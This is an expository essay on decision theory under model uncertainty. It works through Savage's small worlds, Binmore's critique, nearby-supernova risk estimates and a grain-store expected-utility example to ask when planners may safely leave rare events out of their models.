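# Planning for Rare Events Outside One's Model

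## What a decision model leaves out

Planning for rare events outside one's model is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose among options, and in epistemology, the study of knowledge and its limits. It arises because nobody plans with a complete description of the world. An engineer who sizes a storm drain works from rainfall records, a population forecast and a budget, and leaves out war, new diseases and the explosion of a nearby star, although all of these could happen. Most such omissions do no harm, but the ones that do are hard to identify beforehand when the event is very rare, and harder still when the planner has never thought of it.

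### From a situation to a number

A decision model has four parts: a list of options, a list of possible states of the world, a probability for each state, and a value for the result of each option in each state. One example is the choice of whether to carry an umbrella on a day with a 30 per cent chance of rain. The values below run from 0 for the worst result to 10 for the best.

| | Rain (30%) | Dry (70%) |
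| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the umbrella | 7 | 8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

The expected utility of an option is the average of its values across the states, weighted by the probability of each state. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.7, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0. Taking it is therefore the better choice, and remains so as long as the chance of rain is above two in nine, or about 22 per cent.

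*5 Axioms of Decision Making*, Vaniver's post on the discussion site LessWrong, splits decision analysis into two jobs: turning a real situation into mathematics, and then solving the mathematics. The second job is easier. The arithmetic above took two lines, and the same steps work for a much larger table. The first job is harder because the real situation rarely supplies the numbers or the list of possible events. In Vaniver's example of a lottery for toys, the probabilities are given, which the post notes is rare in real life. Somebody also had to decide that the umbrella table would have two columns. It has no column for a gale that turns the umbrella inside out or a phone call that cancels the walk. These are unmodelled events, meaning events that the decision model does not contain.

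### Savage's small worlds

The best-known justification for ranking options by expected utility comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). Savage laid down seven postulates about preference, most of which demand consistency. For example, a person who ranks A above B and B above C must not rank C above A. Anyone who satisfies all seven will choose as though maximising expected utility, with probabilities that express that person's own confidence in each possible state of the world. The theory is usually called Bayesian decision theory, after Bayes' rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in.

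Savage defined a state as a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect out. A person who followed the proverb "look before you leap" to its end would survey every conceivable policy for the rest of his life, in light of every state the world might be in, and settle on one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could carry out the task, even for a picnic or a game of chess, not because the plan might turn out badly. The rival proverb, "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", also has some truth, since nobody can think through every decision in advance.

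Savage's compromise was the small world, a simplified description of the world for use in one decision. People who leave some problems until they arise are really narrowing the current problem until they can plan for everything within it. Savage admitted that he could not say how to choose a small world. He thought it was a matter of judgement and experience, and noted that in practice people agree about it fairly well.

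Savage distinguished two ways a planner can reduce the number of states in a world. The first is to merge states. A cook with one brown egg in a dozen may care only about whether that egg is rotten. The cook then needs only two states, "the brown egg is rotten" and "the brown egg is good." Each covers 2,048 states of the full dozen, because each of the other eleven eggs may be rotten or good, so merging leaves out no possibility. The second way is to delete states, which Savage allowed when the person regards them as virtually impossible.

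For a rare catastrophe, the difference between merging states and deleting them is considerable. A planner who merges states should fill each cell of the table with an average over everything else that might happen, including catastrophes, weighted by probability, while a planner who deletes the catastrophe gives it no weight. But hardly anyone who writes "8" for carrying an umbrella on a dry day has done any averaging, and the finished table doesn't show whether they have.

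Savage saw that the outcomes in a small world are themselves uncertain. In his example, a man named Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. He knows what he would get in each case but not what it would be worth. The convertible is worth its fragility only if he gets his holiday somewhere warm, and the value of the cash depends on illness in the family and on inflation. Savage asked when the probabilities inside a small world would match those of the "grand world", his term for the full situation. He found that, for them to match, the difference in worth between two prizes must not depend on which small-world state occurs. An ordinary lottery meets this condition, since a car is worth the same to its winner whichever number comes up.

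A small world can satisfy every one of Savage's postulates and still give a wrong probability. Suppose a farmer gives drought a 10 per cent chance, and any sum of money would be worth twice as much to him in a drought as in a normal year. His bets for money can be consistent with one another, yet they will match those of someone who gives drought an 18 per cent chance and values money equally in both kinds of year. The double value of the winnings inflates the apparent probability (0.1 × 2, divided by 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1). Savage thought such a world was unlikely to mislead anyone, but he conceded that he had no practical test for one. Checking whether a small world gives the right probabilities requires a view of the grand world, which the small world was meant to make unnecessary.

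### Binmore's restriction

The economist Ken Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, defined a small world as one where it is always feasible to look before you leap. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) argued that Bayesian decision theory is justified only in small worlds.

His argument starts from the fact that Savage's postulates require a person's choices to be consistent but don't require the probabilities behind them to be accurate. A gambler who feels lucky at roulette can satisfy the postulates even if her probabilities have nothing to do with the wheel. Consistency is also not always worth what must be given up to get it. Physicists know that quantum theory and relativity conflict where they overlap, but they keep both because each predicts accurately in its own domain.

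On Binmore's reading, Savage valued consistency because working towards it improves gut feelings. A person imagines each piece of information that might arrive, asks what she would then believe, finds that her answers conflict, and adjusts them until they are consistent. By the end she has considered every possible surprise, and Bayes' rule only saves her from memorising the results. In a large world she cannot finish this exercise, or even list what she might learn. When she learns something whose implications she never worked out, she would be foolish not to think again, and she may reach a different conclusion from the one Bayes' rule would give. Binmore compares people who apply Bayesian decision theory everywhere to people who trust flat geometry on a round earth. He considers the theory as good a modelling tool as any rival, and rejects only the claim that it is the one rational way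 to decide in every situation.

Binmore goes further than Savage did in holding that the theory applies only to small worlds. Savage used small worlds because people have limited time and brains, and he wrote that in principle no harm comes from using the larger of two worlds. Binmore cites "utterly ridiculous" as Savage's verdict on using the theory outside small worlds, but in the original passage Savage applies the phrase to planning a whole life in detail, which is beyond human powers.

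Savage used chess as an example of a task too big to plan, because nobody can consider every possible game in advance. Vaniver puts the supposed number of games at 10 to the power 120. Binmore, however, counts any game as a small world almost by definition. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) supports him with a different test, under which a world is small if the structure of the situation is fully known and large if some relevant aspect may be something nobody has anticipated. Chess is small by this test because its rules fix every position that can arise. The distinction matters because a faster computer helps with a problem that is merely big, but does much less when the model leaves out a relevant possibility.

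### Four ways a model can miss

A decision can turn out badly even when the model behind it is right. Someone who correctly gives rain a 30 per cent chance, leaves the umbrella at home and gets wet was unlucky. *Don't know, can't know* (2011), a paper on risk analysis, puts this uncertainty about events on the lowest of five levels, and Spiegelhalter (2010) used the same scheme on a lecture slide. The other four levels correspond to four ways the model itself can fail.

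The simplest flaw in a decision model is a wrong number. If the true chance of rain is 15 per cent, not 30, taking the umbrella is worth 7.85 and leaving it is worth 8.5, so using the table above would lead to the worse option. More data on rainfall would fix this error.

More data of the same sort does not correct a wrong structure. Binmore's round earth is an example. A surveyor who assumes a flat surface expects the angles of every triangle to add up to 180 degrees, and over a field they will, as nearly as anyone can measure. But a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has angles that add up to 270 degrees. Measuring the sides more finely will not help, because the formula is wrong. In *Escape from model-land* (2019), the statisticians Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith explain why uncertainty about structure is a deeper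 problem than uncertainty about parameters. There are good methods for narrowing down a parameter, which is a number, but it is not clear how anyone would spread probabilities over all the functions a model might have been. In a chaotic system, they add, even a slight error of structure can make a forecast increasingly misleading over time, however exact the starting data.

A known omission is an event that the planner knows about but leaves out of the model. Almost every planner who has heard of nearby supernovas (stars exploding close enough to affect the Earth) leaves them out. This is Savage's deletion of the virtually impossible, and it may be entirely sensible.

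An unforeseen event is one that the planner has not thought of. Binmore gives the example of Isaac Newton, whom nobody blames for failing to consider that velocities near the speed of light do not simply add. Binmore also counts the credit crunch of 2007–2008 among the surprises that large worlds produce. An event can be unforeseen by one planner even if another thought of it and knowingly left it out of their plan.

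Structural mistakes and omissions overlap. The gale missing from the umbrella table could count as an omitted event or as a structural mistake about how well umbrellas work in rain. The distinction between known and unforeseen possibilities matters more, because it determines what a planner can do. Savage considered a cook about to break a sixth egg into a bowl of five good ones, who does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet. He enlarged the table to four states by combining the two states of the egg with the two answers to the culinary question. This method works for any doubt that somebody has raised, but it doesn't help with a question nobody has thought of. Theorists of unawareness, the condition of not having a possibility in mind at all, therefore want to treat it separately from low probability.

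Thompson and Smith have a name for the habit of forgetting all this. Model-land is the imagined world in which the model is perfect, and a planner is in it when she takes frequencies in a simulation for probabilities in the world. A Big Surprise is an important event that the model cannot produce. It may be a known omission or something unforeseen. Within model-land nobody can even state that a Big Surprise is possible, let alone estimate its chance, and Thompson and Smith list setting that chance to zero, openly or by default, among the signs of living there. (Their remedies rely on testing forecasts against outcomes and on expert judgement.)

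### Good by the model and good in its results

"A good decision" can mean the option with the highest expected utility in the model, or one that serves the planner well given everything that can actually happen. The two meanings agree when the model is accurate enough for the choice at hand, but otherwise a planner can calculate everything correctly and still adopt a poor plan.

A single outcome seldom shows whether a decision was sound. Suppose a walker leaves the umbrella at home and stays dry. Staying dry was 70 per cent likely if the chance of rain was 30 per cent, and 85 per cent likely if it was 15 per cent, so one dry afternoon barely helps to tell which chance was correct. The problem is far worse for rare catastrophes. A century without disaster is about 90 per cent likely if the yearly chance of disaster is one in a thousand, and 99.99 per cent likely if it is one in a million,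 so it is weak evidence that the planner was right to ignore the risk.

Repetition makes outcomes informative. Thompson and Smith call a task weather-like when the same forecasting system can be tested against many outcomes. A system that issues a forecast every six hours for five years produces more than 7,000, enough to show where it fails. In what they call climate-like tasks, there may be only one forecast. For example, people calculated whether the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

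A single event that the model could not produce proves the model incomplete, though the absence of such events does not prove it complete. Thompson and Smith say that a Big Surprise invalidates the forecast's probabilities rather than merely updating them. It does not prove that the planner chose badly, because leaving the event out may have been reasonable given its rarity and the cost of preparing for it. Thompson and Smith therefore aim for a way of deciding that everyone involved would still accept whatever the outcome.

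Planners have five policies to choose from. They can plan only for what they can model, or estimate the probability that the model is wrong and include it in the calculation. They can look for an option that gives tolerable results even if the model is wrong. They can prepare for consequences, such as a failed harvest, regardless of the cause. Or they can treat the unforeseen as a separate kind of ignorance that needs its own rules. Defenders of all five can accept expected utility calculations inside a small world, but they disagree about how a planner should deal with what the model leaves out.

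## The supernova example worked through

Few planners would worry about leaving a nearby supernova out of a food plan, and the omission is safe by a wide margin. Astronomers have estimated how close a star would have to be to cause harm and how often one explodes within that distance, so anyone can check the omission using those two figures and a simple decision. The same reasoning does not justify every other omission from a food plan.

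### How a nearby supernova would do harm

Most supernovae near the Earth are core collapses. When a star with at least about eight times the Sun's mass runs out of fuel, its centre collapses and its outer layers explode. The other main kind, Type Ia, happens when a white dwarf (the dense remnant of a smaller star) takes in too much matter from a companion. In *Supernova Triggers for End-Devonian Extinctions*, Fields, Melott and colleagues (2020) estimate that Type Ia explosions near the Earth are about a tenth as frequent as core collapses.

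Fields and colleagues doubt that the blast itself would do much damage to life. The danger comes from radiation, which would do most of its harm by destroying ozone and so exposing life to more of the Sun's ultraviolet light. High-energy radiation breaks up nitrogen molecules in the upper air. The freed nitrogen combines with oxygen to form nitrogen oxides, which turn ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reaction does not use up the nitrogen oxides, so a small quantity can destroy a great deal of ozone. Thomas (2018), in *Photobiological Effects at Earth's Surface Following a 50 pc Supernova*, describes how more of the Sun's UVB, the ultraviolet light between 280 and 315 nanometres, then reaches the ground and the sea. UVB damages DNA, and the single-celled organisms at the base of the marine food chain have little protection from it.

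*X-ray-luminous Supernovae* (Brunton, O'Mahoney and colleagues, 2022) sets out the radiation's arrival on a single timeline of up to three phases. Gamma rays arrive first, with the visible flash. They carry only about one part in 5,000 of the blast's energy and would be lethal only within about 4 parsecs (13 light years). Some supernovae then give off strong X-rays for months or years. Cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei, mostly protons, accelerated by the explosion, arrive last. They carry a tenth or more of the energy, but magnetic fields delay them until hundreds to thousands of years after the light. Both this delay and the duration of the damage matter for any plan with an end date. Ozone would recover from the X-rays in a little over a decade, but the cosmic rays could keep it low for centuries or millennia.

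### Where the danger zone ends

A supernova's lethal distance is the distance within which it could trigger a mass extinction. The usual criterion is a loss of about 30 per cent of the world's ozone, which would nearly double the UVB at the surface. Ozone loss from industrial chemicals peaked at about 5 per cent in the 1990s. The criterion is shaky. Fields and colleagues cite work which found that short exposure to the UVB let in by a 50 per cent loss would not greatly harm the productivity of ocean plankton.

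Early estimates varied widely. Ellis and Schramm (1995), in *Could a nearby supernova explosion have caused a mass extinction?*, calculated that an explosion within 10 parsecs would destroy the ozone layer for about 300 years. A review, *Mass extinctions and supernova explosions* (2016), gives their estimate of the ozone loss as roughly 95 per cent. It also reports that a year later Crutzen and Brühl used a detailed atmospheric model and found much smaller losses, at most 60 per cent at high latitudes and under 20 per cent at the equator. Gehrels, Laird and colleagues (2003), in *Ozone Depletion from Nearby Supernovae*, found that a supernova would have to be within about 8 parsecs to double the harmful ultraviolet light. For the next twenty years, the standard estimate of the dangerous distance was 8 to 10 parsecs.

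Thomas and Yelland (2023), in *Terrestrial Effects of Nearby Supernovae*, found that a supernova could be dangerous from farther away than Gehrels and colleagues had estimated. Gehrels and colleagues had scaled up the cosmic rays that reach the Earth today. Thomas and Yelland calculated how particles of each energy would spread through a tangled magnetic field between the star and the Earth, and fed the result into a NASA model of atmospheric chemistry. They found a global ozone loss of 2 per cent for a supernova at 100 parsecs, 17 per cent at 50 and 62 per cent at 20. At 10 parsecs the loss was only slightly greater, because little ozone remained to destroy. They concluded that 20 parsecs is a good working value for the danger distance, within a possible range of 4 to 160. Most of that range comes from the magnetic field, since a field line running straight from the star to the Sun would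 channel the particles here and one lying across their path would keep them away.

The same paper also lowers an earlier estimate of the dose from muons, the penetrating particles that cosmic rays create when they hit the air. Earlier work had overstated this dose by neglecting how slowly low-energy cosmic rays travel. For a supernova at 50 parsecs, the estimated yearly dose a century after the flash fell from 31.5 millisieverts to 2.66. People now receive about 0.2 millisieverts a year from muons. Thomas and Yelland therefore think muons are unlikely to threaten life if the supernova is more than 20 parsecs away. *Sharp Rise in Cosmic Ray Irradiation of Organisms on Earth* (2024) puts the lethal distance for direct irradiation by cosmic rays at 18 parsecs on one assumption about their energies, and at 3 to 8 parsecs on several others.

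All these estimates left out the X-rays. The idea was old, for Ruderman had suggested in 1974 that some supernovae might emit enough of them to destroy ozone, but nobody had the observations to put a number on it. Gehrels and colleagues had drawn on one well-observed explosion, SN 1987A. Brunton and colleagues collected X-ray measurements of 31 supernovae and worked out a lethal distance for each. The formula is the ordinary one for radiation that spreads out evenly:

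D = √(E / 4πF)

where E is the total energy emitted in X-rays and F is the dose per unit of area that would destroy 30 per cent of the ozone. They set F at 400 kilojoules per square metre. The largest solar flare on record, in 1859, would have had to stay at its peak for about 2.8 years to deliver as much. If one per cent of the energy of a typical blast comes out as X-rays, the formula gives 14 parsecs. For the brightest of the 31, SN 2006jd, the figure was 4.3 per cent, which gives about 30 parsecs. Telescopes had watched each explosion for only part of the time and over a limited band of energies, so Brunton and colleagues allow the brightest a reach of 20 to 50 parsecs.

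SN 1987A came last in the table, with a lethal distance of 0.043 parsecs, far less than the distance to any star except the Sun. Anyone who generalised from it would have concluded that X-rays could be ignored. The powerful emitters are mostly Type IIn supernovae, in which the blast runs into gas that the star shed earlier. These make up only about 7 per cent of core collapses, but the volume of space within lethal range grows with the cube of the lethal distance. If that distance is 30 parsecs for Type IIn and 10 for the rest, the rare type is 0.07 × 3³ = 1.9 times as great a threat as all the others together. If the others are lethal out to 20 parsecs, as Thomas and Yelland think, the ratio drops to about a quarter.

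The critical dose is the weak point in this work, and Brunton and colleagues call it crude. It comes from models of gamma-ray bursts, whose rays penetrate further than the X-rays they counted. Most of those X-rays would stop far above the ozone layer, so the nitrogen oxides would have to drift down before they could do damage. Still, the work shows that the scientists' own model was limited and had a known omission. The published error bars on the older lethal distance could not have allowed for X-rays, because the calculation did not include them.

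Recent work has also reduced the estimated lethal distance. Christoudias, Kirkby and colleagues (2024), in *Earth's atmosphere protects the biosphere from nearby supernovae*, used a full Earth system model, with winds and clouds as well as chemistry, and raised the ionisation of the air by cosmic rays to 100 times its present level. Ozone fell by only about 10 per cent. Thomas and Yelland had found a 17 per cent loss with only about a tenfold increase, so the two teams disagree about the chemistry as well as the star. According to Christoudias and colleagues, some of the reactions that cosmic rays set off make ozone or tie up the molecules that destroy it. Their result counts against the larger lethal distances estimated for cosmic rays, but it does not settle the X-ray question, because they simulated a gamma-ray burst of a few seconds and a long bombardment by cosmic rays, neither of which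 resembles several months of X-rays.

### How often, and how soon

Quintana, Wright and Martínez García (2025) give the best recent estimate of the rate in *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc*. They catalogued 24,706 hot, bright stars within 1,000 parsecs of the Sun, simulated a population that would leave that many alive today, and counted how many of the simulated stars had already exploded. They estimate 2.5 core-collapse supernovae per billion years within 20 parsecs, with a range of 2.2 to 3.6. If the heaviest stars collapse without exploding, as some astronomers believe, the estimate falls to 2.0, with a range of 1.7 to 2.9.

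Fields and colleagues had earlier put the rate within 20 parsecs at about 4 per billion years. Estimates for the whole Galaxy have come down too. Quintana and colleagues' estimate is 2.5 times lower than one from 2005. They attribute the difference to three causes: more accurate distances from the Gaia satellite removed stars from the census, newer models put many of the remaining stars below the mass needed to explode, and the stars live about 25 per cent longer than the older models assumed.

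These revisions have partly cancelled out the growth of the danger zone. Gehrels and colleagues estimated 1.5 supernovae per billion years within 8 parsecs. At the same density, there would be about 23 per billion years within 20 parsecs, roughly ten times what Quintana and colleagues find. The zone's volume has grown sixteenfold since 2003, and it is partly luck that the estimated rate of lethal cosmic-ray events has risen only from 1.5 to between 2 and 2.5 per billion years.

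The seabed contains iron-60 from real supernovae. Iron-60 is a radioactive form of iron with a half-life of 2.62 million years, and *Effect of Supernovae on the Local Interstellar Material* (2018) explains that no natural process on Earth makes it. Whatever the young Earth contained decayed long ago, so any that remains must have fallen from space more recently. *Deep-Ocean Crusts as Telescopes* describes how Knie and colleagues discovered a spike of iron-60 in 2004, in a layer of crust that formed between 2.4 and 3.2 million years ago. Other teams have since found iron-60 in the Indian, Pacific and Atlantic oceans, in lunar soil and in Antarctic snow. *Supernova Dust Evolution Probed by Deep-sea 60Fe Time History* (2022) reports two distinct peaks and a thin fall of iron-60 that continues today. Brunton and colleagues date the older peak to 7 to 8 million years ago.

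The amount of iron gives a rough distance. For the more recent explosion, Fields and colleagues estimate 50 to 100 parsecs, and Thomas and Yelland say there is no direct evidence of any supernova closer than 50 parsecs. *Distances to Recent Near-Earth Supernovae From Geological and Lunar 60Fe* (2023) adds that the star must have been more than 20 parsecs away, since there was no major mass extinction 3 million years ago. That is a fair inference, but it assumes the lethal distance, so the same supernova cannot also be used to test it.

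Iron-60 also can't be used to check the rate of lethal explosions, because only a thousandth of it remains after 26 million years, and a supernova within 20 parsecs happens once in 400 or 500 million years. Fields and colleagues suggest looking instead for plutonium-244, which has a half-life of about 80 million years, in rocks from the end of the Devonian period, 359 million years ago. Spores from that time have malformed spines and dark walls, which would fit damage by UVB, and the species died out over at least thousands of years. Fields and colleagues propose a supernova about 20 parsecs away as the cause, while rival explanations involve volcanoes or a warming climate. Quintana and colleagues note that their rate is consistent with supernovae having caused one or two of the five great extinctions. At 2.5 per billion years, there is about a 70 per cent chance of at least one such explosion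 in the past 500 million years, so this consistency is weak evidence that a supernova caused any particular extinction.

For the next few decades, it is better to look at the stars near the Sun now than at a long-run average. Supernovae come in clusters, because massive stars form in groups and live for only a few million to a few tens of millions of years. One such group, Scorpius–Centaurus, produced about 20 supernovae in the last 10 to 12 million years. Stars heavy enough to collapse are bright and hard to miss. Spica, among the nearest of them, is about 77 parsecs away. Betelgeuse is well over 100 parsecs away, and Thomas and Yelland conclude that a supernova at 100 parsecs would have no noticeable effect on the Earth. White dwarfs, which explode as Type Ia supernovae, are much fainter, so we can be less sure that a list of the nearby ones is complete, although Type Ia supernovae are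 also rarer.

A supernova's cosmic rays arrive centuries or millennia after its light, so any that reach the Earth in the next 50 years must come from an explosion whose light arrived that long ago. Brunton and colleagues count five supernovae recorded in the last thousand years, all at least 1,400 parsecs away. The X-ray phase is therefore the concern for a 50-year plan, and they estimate that lethal Type IIn explosions occur about once per billion years. The calculations below use the higher rate for all core collapses within 20 parsecs, which favours preparing.

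### A lean food system or a large store

Suppose a region is choosing how to feed itself for the next 50 years. It can run a lean system, buying food as people need it and keeping little in reserve, or it can pay for a large store of grain. The values below are in made-up units that keep the arithmetic simple, and each covers the whole 50 years.

| State | Lean | Store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary years | 100 | 98 |
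| Severe crop failure from an unmodelled cause | −1,000 | −200 |
| Hopeless catastrophe | −10,000 | −10,000 |

The region's planners use only the first row. Their decision model may cover prices and rainfall in great detail, but it includes no event that ruins the harvest outright. The lean system comes out ahead in this model, 100 to 98, so the store looks like waste.

To see what the other rows would change, let *o* be the probability of ordinary years, *c* the probability of severe crop failure and *h* the probability of the hopeless catastrophe. The three add up to 1. The expected utility of the store minus that of the lean system is

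(98 − 100) × *o* + (−200 + 1,000) × *c* + (−10,000 + 10,000) × *h* = −2*o* + 800*c*

The hopeless state has dropped out because it is a tied state, one in which every option has the same result, so it adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison. Only states in which the options differ can change their ranking. Savage made this the second postulate of his theory, usually called the sure-thing principle.

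If crop failure has a probability of 1 per cent and the hopeless state has none, the lean system is worth 89 and the store 95.02, a lead of 6.02 for the store. If the probability of the hopeless state then rises to 10 per cent and that of ordinary years falls by 10 percentage points, the values drop to −921 and −914.78, but the store's lead barely changes, to 6.22. It grows by 0.2 because ordinary years, when the store does slightly worse than the lean system, are now less likely.

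A state drops out completely only if the options score exactly the same in it. If the store would save a few people even in the hopeless case, and so scored −9,990 there, the state would count again, with a weight of 10. That weight is small beside 800. If crop failure were impossible, the hopeless catastrophe would need a probability above one in six to justify the store by itself. Whether planners may leave an event out therefore depends on how much their choice would change the result, and not directly on how bad the event is.

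The store is better when 800*c* is greater than 2*o*, that is, when crop failure is more than 1/400 as likely as ordinary years. If the hopeless state is negligibly likely, *o* is 1 − *c*, and the condition becomes 802*c* > 2, or a probability of crop failure above 1 in 401. In general, the break-even probability is the loss from preparing divided by the sum of that loss and the benefit, here 2 / (2 + 800). If the loss in ordinary years were 20 units, the probability of crop failure would have to be above 1 in 41.

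A chance of 1 in 401 over 50 years works out to one crop failure in about 20,000 years. The store is worth having if causes outside the model ruin the harvest more often than that.

### Putting the supernova into the table

A supernova could belong in either of the lower rows. If it destroyed ozone for about a decade, as the X-rays might, a large store could carry people through the worst harvests. If cosmic rays kept the ozone low for a thousand years, the damage would outlast any store, and the supernova would belong nearer the tied row. *The Habitability of the Galactic Bulge* gives a distance of about 0.04 parsecs for an explosion that would wipe out all life on an Earth-like planet, compared with 8 parsecs for one that could cause a mass extinction. The assumption most favorable to storing food is that every supernova within 20 parsecs causes a crop failure in which the store gains its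 full 800 units.

At two supernovae per billion years, the chance of one in 50 years is 2 × 50 / 1,000,000,000, or 1 in 10 million. The store is worthwhile only if the chance is at least 1 in 401, so the supernova is about 25,000 times too improbable to justify it. The supernova alone would justify the store only if the store cost less than 0.00008 units instead of 2.

Other rates change the size of the gap:

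| Supernovae counted | Per billion years | Chance in 50 years | Times too small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within 20 parsecs, if the heaviest stars do not explode (Quintana and colleagues) | 2.0 | 1 in 10 million | 25,000 |
| Within 20 parsecs, if they do (Quintana and colleagues) | 2.5 | 1 in 8 million | 20,000 |
| Within 20 parsecs (Fields and colleagues) | 4 | 1 in 5 million | 12,500 |
| Within 20 parsecs, at the density of 2003 (Gehrels and colleagues) | 23 | 1 in 850,000 | 2,100 |
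| Everything within 100 parsecs (Christoudias and colleagues) | 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 |

The last row is there because the lethal distance may be the wrong measure for a food plan. A supernova too distant to cause a mass extinction might still spoil several harvests. Christoudias and colleagues put the rate of supernovae within 100 parsecs at about one per million years. Nobody claims that every one of them would ruin the harvest, but even if they all did, the chance would still be 50 times too small.

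The region can safely leave the supernova out because the estimated risk falls short of the break-even point by much more than any plausible error in the model. That gap is a better reason than any single estimate of the supernova's probability. Astronomers may well revise the lethal distance again, and the X-ray work shows that the next revision could come from something absent from today's calculations. But a revision would have to multiply the rate of harmful explosions by many thousands to change the region's choice, and the revisions of the past twenty years, though large for astronomers, were far smaller. The same reasoning would not justify leaving out a hazard that fell short of the break-even point by a factor of two.

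### One cause and the whole class

The second row of the grain-store table reads "from an unmodelled cause", and a supernova is only one such cause. A volcanic eruption that dimmed the Sun, a new wheat disease or a war that stopped the fertiliser trade would also count if the planners had left it out, as would any cause nobody has thought of. The chance of crop failure from all these causes together is what matters to the region. A planner who shows that the supernova risk is negligible has therefore learned almost nothing about the total.

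The mistake is easy to make when a planner considers causes one at a time. Suppose there are 500 independent causes of crop failure, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 over the 50 years. She correctly rejects each one as about 250 times too improbable to justify a store by itself, and so prepares for none of them. Yet the chance that at least one will happen is about 1 in 200, twice the probability needed to justify a store.

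A single overlooked cause with a probability of 1 in 300 would be enough to justify the store, because the class is at least as probable as its most likely member. The argument therefore works even if the causes are few or unequal in probability.

Splitting the causes more finely makes the error worse. A planner could divide the entry "a large volcanic eruption" into separate entries for each volcano, and then for each decade in which it might erupt. She can make each entry as improbable as she likes this way without changing the danger to the harvest. Anyone who adopts a de minimis threshold, a probability below which a possibility counts as zero, therefore has to say whether it applies to each cause or to the total. In the grain-store decision it must apply to the total, because the store helps whichever cause spoils the crop. In Savage's terms, the planner should merge all the causes that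 lead to the same results before asking whether the merged state is improbable enough to delete.

None of this proves that the region should build the store. A class of events can have many members and still be improbable. Some of its members may be harvest failures so long or so complete that the store would make no difference, so the two options would do equally well and those cases would not affect the comparison. Other unmodelled events could favour the lean system. A fire in the granary, for example, would leave the region with the cost of the grain and none of the benefit. A full comparison would weigh such losses against the 800 units gained in a crop failure.

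To dismiss the class, a planner needs an upper limit on the combined probability of all its members. Astronomers can supply one for supernovae because the stars that might explode are bright enough to count, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how long each star lives. For unmodelled causes of crop failure, the limit would have to be about one event in 20,000 years for all causes combined, including those nobody has listed.

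## The case for planning only for what can be modelled

Nobody can count every possible cause of crop failure the way astronomers can count the stars that might explode. One response is to choose the best option in the decision model and ignore everything outside it. Much everyday planning works this way, and there are five serious arguments for it. Unmodelled effects may cancel out. They may be too improbable to matter. Any probability a planner gives them may be invented. Preparing for them uses money and attention that could go to likelier problems. Finally, planners can revise the model when something new happens.

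### Effects that might cancel out

The grain-store table has a row for unmodelled events that ruin the harvest, but none for unmodelled events that make the store itself harmful. For example, a mould could poison the stored grain and sicken the whole region before anyone traces the cause. A region that bought its food from many suppliers would avoid this. The table below adds this backfire state and omits the tied state, which cannot affect the choice.

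| State | Lean | Store | Store minus lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary years | 100 | 98 | −2 |
| Severe crop failure from an unmodelled cause | −1,000 | −200 | +800 |
| The store backfires | 100 | −700 | −800 |

If *b* is the probability of a backfire, the store's lead over the lean system is now −2*o* + 800*c* − 800*b*. When *b* equals *c*, the last two terms cancel, however large the probabilities are. If both are 1 per cent, the lean system is worth 89 and the store 87.04, a difference of 1.96, which is close to the 2 units that the planners found by looking at ordinary years alone. A planner who has no idea what lies outside the model might think that unmodelled events are as likely to favour one option as the other. If so, the planner can choose using the modelled row alone.

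The philosopher Hilary Greaves examines this reasoning in *Cluelessness* (2016) and rejects the idea that the unforeseeable effects of ordinary acts actually cancel out. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and so changes everything those children go on to do. The good and bad effects partly offset each other, but the total behaves like a random walk, such as the running score in a game where heads adds a point and tails subtracts one. After 10,000 tosses, the score is on average about 80 points from zero, and that average distance grows with the square root of the number of tosses. The net effect of helping the old lady is almost certainly much larger than the good it does her, and nobody can know whether it is good or bad.

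Cancellation in expectation is more plausible. We can imagine a chain of events in which helping the old lady produces a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. Every such story has an exact counterpart in which walking past her produces the dictator, and we have no reason to believe one more than the other. If the two stories are equally probable, they add nothing to the difference in expected value, so the choice depends on the foreseeable effects. Greaves treats this as a simple problem of cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

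The step from "no reason to prefer either" to "equally probable" is called the principle of indifference. Many philosophers reject it because its answers depend on how someone divides the possibilities. A book of unknown colour has a one-in-two chance of being red if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a one-in-ten chance if they are ten colours including red. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but argues that some narrower version must be true. Statisticians who analyse medical trials often start by spreading probability evenly over the possibilities, and few people would reject their doctor's advice for that reason. The paired stories about the dictator also seem a clear case for the narrower version, though nobody has yet stated it precisely.

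Other cases have no such pairing. Greaves calls cluelessness complex when there are some reasons to expect the unforeseeable effects of one act to be substantially better, other reasons to expect the reverse, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this does good and that it does harm. These arguments are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not justify treating the two conclusions as equally probable.

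The grain store also departs from the simple pattern. People can eat stored grain when a harvest fails, which is a reason to expect the store to help in a class of unmodelled events. The chance of poisoned grain gives no matching reason to expect harm. In a footnote, Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable, however unlikely, if the choice changes its probability in a definite way. Starvation after a failed harvest is such an effect, so it belongs in the comparison from the start. Only the remaining effects, which nobody has reason to connect with one option more than the other, can cancel out.

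A planner who sets *b* equal to *c* therefore needs a fairly exact reason for doing so. If the probability of crop failure is 1 per cent, the store is the better choice once the probability of a backfire drops below about 0.75 per cent. If the probability of crop failure is 10 per cent, the lean system is better only if the probability of a backfire is at least 9.8 per cent.

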